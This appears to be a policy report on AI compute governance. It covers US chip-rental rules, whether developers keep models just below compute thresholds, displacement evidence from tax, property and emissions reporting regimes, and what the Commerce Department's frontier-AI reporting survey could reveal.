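Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals. Earlier in November, it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* in Tom's Hardware. This matches the 50% test but not the new threshold, so an operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still need a licence for a Chinese customer with 4,000 chips.

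The timing will make the rule's effect hard to isolate. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Within about three weeks, Nvidia told operators to limit their Chinese business, the new rule took effect, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List. If Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia fall in early 2027, any of these could be the reason. Operators may also have turned away Chinese customers before the rule appeared, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported on 12 November that it was coming.

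In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The plan would cover Malaysian, Chinese and American operators. It would give the Malaysian government a rough way to detect missing chips. A data centre that had imported 8,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts to run them all at full load, not counting cooling. If it used only 4 megawatts, officials could ask whether the other chips were idle, in storage or no longer in the country.

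The disclosures of chip imports and power use would help detect smuggling but not rentals to Chinese companies, because they do not show who is renting the chips. To detect those rentals, Malaysia would need customer records like those the American rule directs suppliers to request. Malaysia has a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

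## Do size thresholds lead companies to stay below them?

When a duty starts at a certain size, a company near that size may decide to stay below it. If enough companies do, an unusual number end up just under the threshold, which economists call bunching. Researchers have measured bunching among French firms and American banks. Nobody appears to have published a study that tested for bunching among AI models near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the thresholds in the European and New York laws.

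Testing whether size thresholds lead companies to stay below them would be difficult because most developers keep their training compute secret. Better training methods also produce capable models below the thresholds, whether or not anyone is trying to avoid a law.

### How to measure bunching

To estimate bunching, an analyst counts the companies or models of each size, fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and uses the curve to predict how many there should be just below the threshold. The estimate is the number observed there in excess of the prediction. A gap just above the threshold makes the estimate more convincing, because companies that held back to stay below the threshold would otherwise have been above it.

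If the curve predicts 10 models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and the analyst finds 16, the 60% excess could be due to chance. Assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as is usual for independent events, a band that contains 10 models on average will contain 16 or more about 5% of the time. An analyst who checked ten such bands would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one excess this large, even if no developer had deliberately stayed below the threshold.

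The prediction of 10 may be wrong too. If the right number were 13, chance would produce 16 or more about 24% of the time. If 40 models were predicted and 64 found, the excess would still be 60%, but it would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The best evidence on bunching therefore comes from rules that affect many companies.

### French firms and American banks

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms to estimate what these laws cost. It adds the laws to a standard economic model in which more productive firms grow larger. In such a model, a firm that would have grown slightly past 50 employees stays at 49, while a much more productive firm grows anyway and bears the cost. The distortion in firm sizes therefore indicates how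 expensive the laws are.

Garicano and colleagues found that the cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees who each cost €40,000 a year, that would be €46,000. The wider effects are less certain because they depend on how wages respond. Garicano and colleagues estimated in a working-paper version that the economy would lose less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, but more than 5% if wages could not fall. Small firms gained from the laws, and workers lost the most.

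The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks when their assets passed $10 billion and again at $50 billion. In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) estimated the cost of the rules from how banks adjusted their size. According to Columbia Business School, their analysis of 19 years of bank reports found that banks bunched at both thresholds after the Act but not before it. There was no bunching at other round numbers, such as $20 billion and $40 billion, so a general preference for round numbers cannot explain the result.

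The rules did not have to be very expensive to have this effect. Alvero and colleagues estimate that they cost banks at the $10 billion threshold 0.41% of annual profit, or $410,000 for a bank that earns $100 million, though banks' own estimates are much higher. Some banks may only have postponed crossing the threshold. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid or delay the extra cost.

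### Why nobody can yet do the same for AI

The most detailed public list of large models comes from Epoch AI and ends in mid-2025. It contains 33 models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 below that level.

Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If many developers had been avoiding the threshold, there should have been a gap in that range. But the EU's duties for these models began only in August 2025, after the list ends, so developers had less reason to avoid the threshold when they trained the models.

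The estimates are also too imprecise for a bunching test. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It often infers a language model's compute from the model's test scores when the developer publishes too little to calculate it directly. Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew.

| Model | Known compute | Estimate from test scores | Correct side of 10^25? |
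|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two models were just below 10^25, and the method put both above it. A bunching test depends on models just below the threshold, so an analyst who relied on these estimates could miss a real bunch or find one that didn't exist.

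Missing data makes this worse. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, only 44 have known training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for training compute. A developer that had deliberately stayed just below a threshold might be especially reluctant to publish its figure.

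Developers' public statements do not show whether they deliberately keep models below the thresholds. Inflection AI reported 10^25 operations for its Inflection-2 model. Anthropic said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI infers between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That range covers almost the whole gap between the European and New York thresholds. No developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a model below a threshold on purpose, but one that had would have little reason to announce it.

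A developer could also avoid European rules by not releasing its model in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

A bunching test may eventually become possible as the number of large models grows. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The test would still need accurate figures for the models on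 both sides of the threshold.

### What a developer would give up

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that developers can't easily avoid compute thresholds, because using less compute generally produces a less capable model. This argument is much stronger for a developer far above the threshold than for one slightly above it.

The compute used for notable training runs reportedly grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under the 10^26 threshold would set itself back about seven weeks. Cutting a planned run of 5 × 10^26 would set it back fourteen months, which could leave it well behind its competitors. Developers that would only just have qualified are therefore more likely to stay below the threshold, while the leading companies have good reason to accept the duties.

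The benefit of staying below the threshold also differs between the two laws. In New York, a company with too little revenue to count as a large developer faces only lighter duties, and avoiding them would save little compared with the price of the training run. In the EU, passing 10^25 operations triggers requirements for model evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity, and a run of that size costs only about $18 million at the rental price used earlier. Bunching, if it occurs, is therefore more likely below the EU threshold.

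### How better methods move capable models below a threshold

Avoidance should produce an excess of models just below the threshold, and only after developers knew that the law was coming. A capable model below the threshold is not by itself evidence of avoidance, because improvements in training methods affect models of every size and would happen without the law.

Developers already want to save money on chips, and Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give them another incentive to use less compute. An outsider who sees a more efficient model therefore cannot tell how much the law contributed.

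In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) presents evidence of rapid efficiency gains. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

These comparisons probably overstate how much compute developers saved. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a model with a twentieth of the parameters and 20 times the text uses about the same compute. Hooker's figures show that small models improved a great deal, but some of this may have come from longer training.

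Distilling a small model from a larger one can save much more compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), a joint essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a small model distilled from one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 6 × 10^24 and would fall below both thresholds. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may be quite different for current models.

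Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to distil large models into smaller ones, which are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one. According to the essay, regulators typically count only the compute used to train the smaller model. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but Biden's order did not. Whether a model exceeds a threshold can therefore depend on the counting rule.

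Developers can also improve a model greatly by training it further after the main run. The essay compares GPT-4o with o1, a later OpenAI model that it says was probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's main run, although OpenAI has not published the figures. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

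*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's Act and Biden's order do not mention this extra compute. New York's law does not count it either. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At those rates, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26.

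Extra thinking time helps a model only up to a point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute per answer. The paper also explains that lawmakers cannot simply count this compute toward the threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

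Spreading a training run over several sites does not reduce the number of operations, so a law that counts the whole run still covers the developer, but outsiders will find the run harder to detect. Hooker warns that it may be infeasible to trace decentralised training on hardware that belongs to many participants. She does not measure how common such training is or how large a model it can produce. A customer who divides a run among cloud providers creates a similar problem, but in decentralised training some of the participants may not be cloud providers.

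### The case against compute thresholds, and the reply

Hooker mainly objects that lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 without explaining why those numbers mark a change in risk. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task falls with more compute, but they have a poor record of predicting which specific abilities will appear. A threshold covers many harmless models if lawmakers set it too low and almost no models if they set it too high.

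She also thinks the laws leave too much unclear about what to count. Some models have several specialised parts and use only a few of them for any one question, so developers could count the training of all the parts or only the active ones. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, and each model may be well below the threshold even if their combined compute exceeds it.

A single threshold also suits some fields better than others. The biological model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the lower threshold in Biden's order by a factor of six but did not appear to pose clearly greater risks than earlier models. A general model with some biological abilities, however, could be subject to the higher threshold because most of its training data was not biological.

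Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer attention, and tests of its capabilities would determine which safeguards it needed.

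They compare this to the EU's rules for very large online platforms, which must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users. User numbers are easy to measure and identify the platforms most worth examining, though they do not show that a platform is harmful. Compute has another advantage, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, while capability tests require a finished model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones, which is a reason to start paying attention before tests are possible.

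Hooker's objections are strongest against a law that uses compute to decide which safeguards a model must have. They matter less for a register, where wrongly including a harmless model mainly creates some paperwork. But a register can also miss dangerous models, and the argument for using compute as a first filter does not fully answer that problem.

This problem has become more serious since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the compute. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total in leading models. New York's law counts this training, but it weights every operation equally,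 however much capability the operation adds.

The essay still supports using compute to choose which models to examine, because the companies that spend the most will probably continue to produce the leading capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same point about earlier language models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, is more critical and argues that the EU's thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

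A fixed threshold will also become less selective as chips get cheaper and more models pass it. A threshold that 200 models pass is not very selective. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered, but would also exclude more of the efficient models that worry its critics. Heim and Koessler acknowledge reasons to move the threshold in both directions, and suggest adding other measures, such as a model's capabilities or number of users.

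Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of performance. A law covering the top 10% by compute would include about 16 of the 162 notable models in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030. Developers could not know in advance exactly where the threshold would be, so it would be harder to stay just below it, but they also could not be sure at the start of a training run whether they had to notify anyone.

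In the EU, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which reduces the benefit of staying just under it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A developer that kept a highly capable model just below 10^25 operations could therefore still face the duties that apply above the threshold, provided the Commission found out about the model.

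## What have selective registers in finance and pollution shown about displacement?

Nobody has measured how much AI activity moves when only some companies have to report. The evidence is better for tax, property and pollution rules, because researchers have had data on both the actors that had to report and those that did not. Most studies of these rules use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the covered group with the change in an uncovered group over the same period.

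### Bank deposits and the treaties of 2009

In April 2009, the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Each treaty applied only to the two jurisdictions that signed it. Once France and Switzerland had amended their treaty, French officials could ask about a French resident's Swiss account, but not about an account in a haven that had no treaty with France.

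*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes recordings of a wealth manager for one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested sending the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

To find out how common this was, Johannesen and Zucman obtained restricted quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. After a country and a haven signed a treaty, deposits between them fell by about 11% compared with pairs that had no treaty. If about half of all the deposits belonged to tax evaders, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' own deposits fell by about 22%.

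Much of this money seems to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty. Deposits in havens that had a treaty with the country did not rise. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed six such treaties on average, which would imply an increase of about 7% in the havens without one. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

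Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall after a treaty. This suggests that a general decline in banking in the more cooperative havens did not cause the pattern. The estimate of displacement is less secure than the estimate of the fall. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for all year-to-year changes in each home country and each haven, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect a shift to other havens. Their data also leave out shares and bonds, which make up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland.

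Most tax evaders left their money where it was, probably because the treaties rarely led countries to exchange information. Officials requesting information had to name a taxpayer and document their suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different client of that bank, fewer than 5% of those clients would have been covered.

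The havens also made the target of 12 treaties easier to meet by signing some with each other. These made up almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 and did nothing to help France or Germany collect tax.

### Automatic reporting, with the United States outside it

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which countries began to apply in 2016, tax authorities no longer need to suspect someone before they receive information about that person's foreign accounts. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income every year to the local tax authority, which passes the reports to the account holder's home country. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*). The United States does not take part, although it has its own scheme for finding Americans'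 foreign accounts.

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) uses similar deposit data from late 2014 to September 2017. After a tax haven passed its CRS law, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to deposits in other countries, or by about $46 billion across the havens. After banks in the first CRS countries began collecting information in January 2016, foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% relative to those in other non-haven countries, or by about $60 billion. In the journal version, the fall in the havens is 11.5%, and the dollar amounts are about $45 billion and $55 billion.

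In both versions, more money arrived in the United States than left the havens in the sample, so some of it must have come from elsewhere. The data do not track individual deposits. The estimate also depends on a single country, and anything else that led foreigners to put more money into American banks in 2016 would look like displacement. Casi and colleagues found no unusual change in American GDP and no similar increase in other attractive countries, which makes a coincidence less likely. They caution, however, that not all of the increase is due to the CRS.

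Some people changed the type of asset they owned as well as its location. The CRS did not cover property, and Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or about $45 billion, went into British real estate. Those figures imply that roughly $500 billion left the havens in all. A study limited to bank deposits would have missed the shift into property.

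Other owners could avoid being identified by holding their accounts through companies. Under the CRS, a bank must identify the owners of a "passive" company, one that mainly holds investments, but not those of an "active" company with an ordinary business. The company declares which kind it is, and the bank is supposed to check. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the reported wealth, and about half of that wealth was in entities classed as active. Many of these entities may really have been active, so the figure does not show how many owners chose the label to stay hidden.

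Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man point to another route. The bank did not itself have to report 81% of the wealth owned by residents of CRS countries, because the rules allowed it to leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Some of these were controlled by the bank's clients, who were in effect reporting on themselves.

A person can also buy a second nationality for as little as $100,000 and have the bank send its reports to the new country. Parrinello cites a study by Langenmayr and Zyska, which found that tax-haven deposits from countries selling citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began.

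However, the CRS appears to have worked well in Denmark. Researchers using Danish tax records estimated that it closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Most of the money stayed offshore, but Danish officials could now see it. So when offshore wealth is stable, people may have kept evading tax or begun to comply, and only data on what they declared can show which. Johannesen and Zucman had used such data to study the 2009 treaties. They found that the share of interest from Swiss accounts that Europeans declared at home improved no more in countries that had signed a treaty than in those that had not.

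Denmark may not be typical. Parrinello expects smaller gains where tax authorities receive poor data or cannot use them, and notes that havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. In another study that Parrinello cites, strong enforcement in the havens raised the amount of money people brought home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

### Cash purchases of American homes

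In January 2016, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began to order title insurers in selected areas to report who was behind any company that bought an expensive home without a loan. Title insurers protect buyers against flaws in the seller's ownership. In 2025, the price threshold was $300,000 in most covered areas and $50,000 in Baltimore, according to the American Land Title Association's *FinCEN Renews Real Estate Geographic Targeting Orders* (2025).

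A buyer who wanted to stay anonymous could choose a cheaper home, take out a mortgage or buy in a county that the orders did not cover.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, looked for such changes in millions of property transactions from 2014 to 2019 and found almost none. The orders reached different counties at different times, so they could compare counties already under an order with others. Cash purchases by companies fell by 4.3%, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide*, but purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not cover, fell by 5.6%. Company cash purchases above the price threshold rose by 5.5%. All three changes were small enough to be due to chance, and house prices did not respond either.

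A small group could have reacted strongly without much effect on these totals. If 10% of the companies paying cash had something to hide and half of those stopped buying, total purchases would fall by only 5%, about the size of the changes that Collin and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Buyers may also have given the insurer a false name and gone ahead, which would not change the number of purchases.

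Hundtofte and Rantala studied the same orders and reached the opposite conclusion. The blog post *Ownership Transparency Works* describes their working paper as finding a "stunningly large" fall in anonymous cash purchases. Even if they are right, the fall does not show whether the buyers gave up, borrowed the money or bought in their own names. Collin and colleagues used newer statistical methods, so their result probably deserves more weight. But because the studies disagree, this case is only weak evidence that a reporting duty has no effect.

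In August 2024, FinCEN issued a national rule to replace the local orders, according to ALTA, and later postponed it to March 2026. A national rule prevents buyers from avoiding the duty by choosing another county. They can still avoid it by taking out a mortgage, because the rule applies only to purchases without one.

### Power plants on both sides of a threshold

Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons a year to report their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures on a searchable map, but the program does not limit emissions. The about 8,000 facilities that report produce about half of the country's emissions.

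*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studies power plants because the government already collected emissions data from plants of every size. The data therefore included emissions from plants below the threshold, both before and after the programme began. The main sample covers 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018.

After 2010, the reporting plants emitted about 7% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than plants that did not have to report. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of about 4% to 11%. Plants that burned coal or oil were more likely to change their main fuel if they had to report. Yang and colleagues argue that cheap natural gas, which gave many plants a reason to switch anyway, doesn't explain why plants that had to report switched more often.

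Yang and colleagues then looked at companies that owned plants on both sides of the threshold. Emission rates at these companies' exempt plants rose by 25% to 56%, compared with exempt plants whose owners had no reporting plants. The average reporting company showed no significant change across all its plants combined. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies moved emissions to plants where the public would not notice them.

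The evidence for this is much weaker than for the 7% reduction. Only about 50 of the 744 company-level observations, one per company per year, are of a company with no reporting plant that year. The lower estimate of 25% is also only weakly statistically significant.

Displacement to exempt plants could also have cancelled only a small part of a large reduction at reporting plants. The average company in the sample had four reporting plants and between one and two exempt ones. If each reporting plant emitted a million tons a year, a 7% cut with the same output would save 280,000 tons. An exempt plant has to start reporting once it reaches 25,000 tons a year, so two of them could emit at most 50,000 tons, including what they emitted before. The company averages may have shown no change because the sample was too small to detect one.

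Other studies suggest that publishing emissions data matters more than reporting it. Tomar (2023) found that industrial facilities in the same programme cut emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Measuring emissions without publishing them did not seem to have this effect. According to Tomar, managers compared their figures with those of similar facilities and worried about future laws. The power plants' data had been public before 2010 but were hard to find and use, so Yang and colleagues attribute their result to greater publicity. They also cite Matisoff, who found that states' mandatory reporting programmes had no effect on power plants' emissions.

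### What made displacement more likely

| Duty | How easily the activity could move | Uncovered substitute | What officials did with the reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank treaties | Easily | Havens without a treaty | Few requests, each needing a named suspect | Deposits moved to other havens |
| CRS | Easily | United States, property, some companies | Yearly exchange, with uneven enforcement | Some deposits moved, but more became visible |
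| Home purchases | Homes are fixed, but buyers can choose | Mortgages, other counties, cheaper homes | Used them in investigations | Disputed, probably little change |
| Emissions | Plants are fixed, but their fuel and output can change | Smaller plants | Published them, without limiting emissions | Reporting plants cut emission rates, exempt ones may have raised them |

These cases differ in too many ways for the table to show which condition mattered most, so the evidence within individual studies is more useful. Johannesen and Zucman found that deposits moved only to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country and had not taken part in an earlier European scheme to tax savings. Each additional treaty raised deposits in those havens by 1.8%. This is good evidence that the absence of a duty attracted the money, which was not simply spreading among all the havens.

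However, an available substitute does not lead to displacement unless people have enough reason to use it. Home buyers could avoid the FinCEN orders by borrowing or by buying in a county the orders did not cover, but most apparently did not. Many companies that buy homes have no need for secrecy, whereas a tax evader whose bank reports him may owe years of back taxes and penalties.

Enforcement encourages people with something to hide to leave the covered class, but it also makes hiding riskier, which can persuade them to comply. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether they can still find somewhere that does not report. The treaties were weakly enforced and left many havens uncovered, so owners had little reason to declare their money and could easily move it.

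Publishing a company's figures puts it under pressure from investors, customers and competitors as well as officials. Plants owned by listed companies reduced their emission rates by about 10%, compared with 6% at other plants. The same pressure gives a company a reason to improve its published figures by moving activity to places where they aren't published.

### Which results apply to AI compute

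The deposit studies are most relevant to small amounts of rented computing. A customer who runs a finished model on a few hundred chips can copy it to another provider and run it there. If only some providers checked their customers, customers who wanted to avoid the checks could switch providers almost as easily as the owners of Swiss accounts moved their money.

A large training run is harder to move than a bank deposit. A bank in Singapore can easily accept another $160 million, but a cloud provider can accept a run of 10^26 operations only if it has about 29,000 suitable, interconnected chips free. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a duty that covered all five would leave developers much less room to move elsewhere than the 2009 treaties left depositors.

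Data centres move even more slowly, because their owners would have to find new land and electricity, but a company can build its next one elsewhere. Casi and colleagues saw a response in bank deposits within a few months, but researchers doing a similar study of data centres might find nothing for several years and wrongly conclude that there was no displacement. They would have to include permits and construction plans as well as computers already in use.

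More than a hundred countries joined the CRS, but money still flowed into the one major financial centre that had not. The November 2026 chip rule leaves a similar gap for computing that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, though American providers could refuse these customers.

Developers and their customers could use companies to avoid the rules, much as the owners of bank accounts did. The distinction between active and passive companies resembles the chip rule's exemption for recommender systems, because both require an outsider to judge a description that the customer supplies. The trust companies in the Isle of Man resemble cloud resellers, particularly if a customer controls the reseller that is supposed to check that customer. New York's group revenue test and the chip rule's ultimate-parent test partly prevent this kind of avoidance, but neither helps if the company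 conceals its owners.

The amount of displacement found in the tax results does not apply to AI developers. A tax evader who moves his money may save far more than the move costs him, but a developer that left New York to avoid registering would lose its customers there and avoid only some paperwork and a share of the agency's costs.

The FinCEN orders are a closer match for New York's registration duty, since both mainly require companies to tell an agency who owns them. If Collin and colleagues are right that buyers hardly reacted, there is little reason to expect registration alone to cause displacement. The comparison is imperfect because New York will publish the names of the developers that register, whereas home buyers reported by an insurer could remain unknown to the public. But the companies large enough to qualify are already well known, so the list will reveal little they would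 want to hide.

The effect of publishing emissions probably does not carry over to New York's law as it stands. Investors can easily compare power plants by their emissions per unit of electricity, but a list of developers' names and a set of safety frameworks give them no similar measure, and New York keeps the quarterly risk summaries confidential.

The emissions studies suggest that if a law did publish a comparable figure, such as the number of incidents for each frontier model, developers would try to improve it. They might make those models safer, or move risky work to models below the compute threshold. New York's threshold counts only training compute, so the use of an exempt model would face no cap like the 25,000 tons that limited emissions from small power plants. A developer could therefore move a large share of its activity to an exempt model without crossing the threshold.

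## Does observing a group without regulating it yield useful information?

An agency can always collect facts about AI companies, but the facts may make no difference to anyone. A reasonable test of usefulness is whether the information could change the decision of someone who did not already have it.

Suppose an electricity company is considering a $100 million power line for new data centres, and thinks there is a 30% chance that demand will justify it. If it builds the line and nobody needs it, it wastes $100 million. If it doesn't build and the demand appears, shortages cost $400 million. The expected loss is 0.7 × 100 = $70 million from building and 0.3 × 400 = $120 million from not building, so it builds. A perfectly accurate survey of data centres would let the company avoid the $70 million expected loss, so the survey would be worth up to that amount.

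If the company was already 90% sure that it needed the line, the expected waste would be $10 million, and the survey could be worth at most that much. If the company had already signed an irreversible construction contract, the survey would be worth nothing to this decision, however accurate it was.

### The Commerce Department's survey of AI developers

President Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect information about the most powerful AI models and the largest computing clusters. In January 2024, the White House announced that the Department had begun requiring companies to report. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) concludes that the announcement referred to a mandatory pilot survey.

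The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to follow the pilot with regular reports, which it proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which it also uses to survey industries such as semiconductors. An American company would have had to report every quarter if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

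- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come to possess a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits a second

The reporting threshold for clusters equals the peak speed of about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster just above the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would be too small to report but could complete the same run in about 73 days.

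This could have left a gap if a foreign company rented those 40,000 chips from an American provider, because the provider's cluster would be below the threshold and the customer might not count as American. The Department's separate proposal on cloud customers might have revealed the customer's training run. The law firm Steptoe (2024) points out that the reporting proposal covered foreign branches of American companies but did not mention their subsidiaries, so a company might have avoided reporting by having a foreign subsidiary do the training.

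The first report could be short. According to the proposed text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, companies would send it by email. The Bureau would then ask questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear. The questions could cover:

- current and planned training, and its protection against attack
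- who owns and holds a model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous
- other safety and national security concerns

A company that stopped its reportable activities would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. Failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. The fine alone would be very small compared with the $184 million training cost calculated earlier.

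The Bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. Even if all 15 filed every quarter, the Bureau would receive only 60 notifications a year, though the answers to its questions could be long. Steptoe notes that the Bureau could only collect information, not order a company to change its security or testing.

### What did the Bureau learn?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), mentions the pilot survey but gives no findings from it. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* reported that the pilot had "found" that the new reports would be vital, but the Bureau only predicted this in the release and did not attribute it to the pilot.

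The Bureau estimated the number of companies and said that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The pilot survey may have contributed to both statements, which would help officials decide where to set a threshold. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rest of the survey was useful without knowing what the companies answered.

The planned questions can still be compared with the test. The judgements in this table are estimates, since the Bureau never published any answers.

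| Information | Could officials already get it? | Decision it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Training planned in the next six months | Rarely | When to arrange independent tests |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly not | Whether to offer help or require better security |
| Red-teaming results | Partly, because some developers publish them | Whether to examine a model more closely |
| Existence of a large cluster | Often, from its buildings and power supply | Where to ask further questions |

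Developers' plans are probably the most valuable information to collect. If officials learn about a training run six months ahead, they can prepare tests before the developer releases the model. They may be able to learn about the model from the news after its release, but by then the decision to release it can no longer change.

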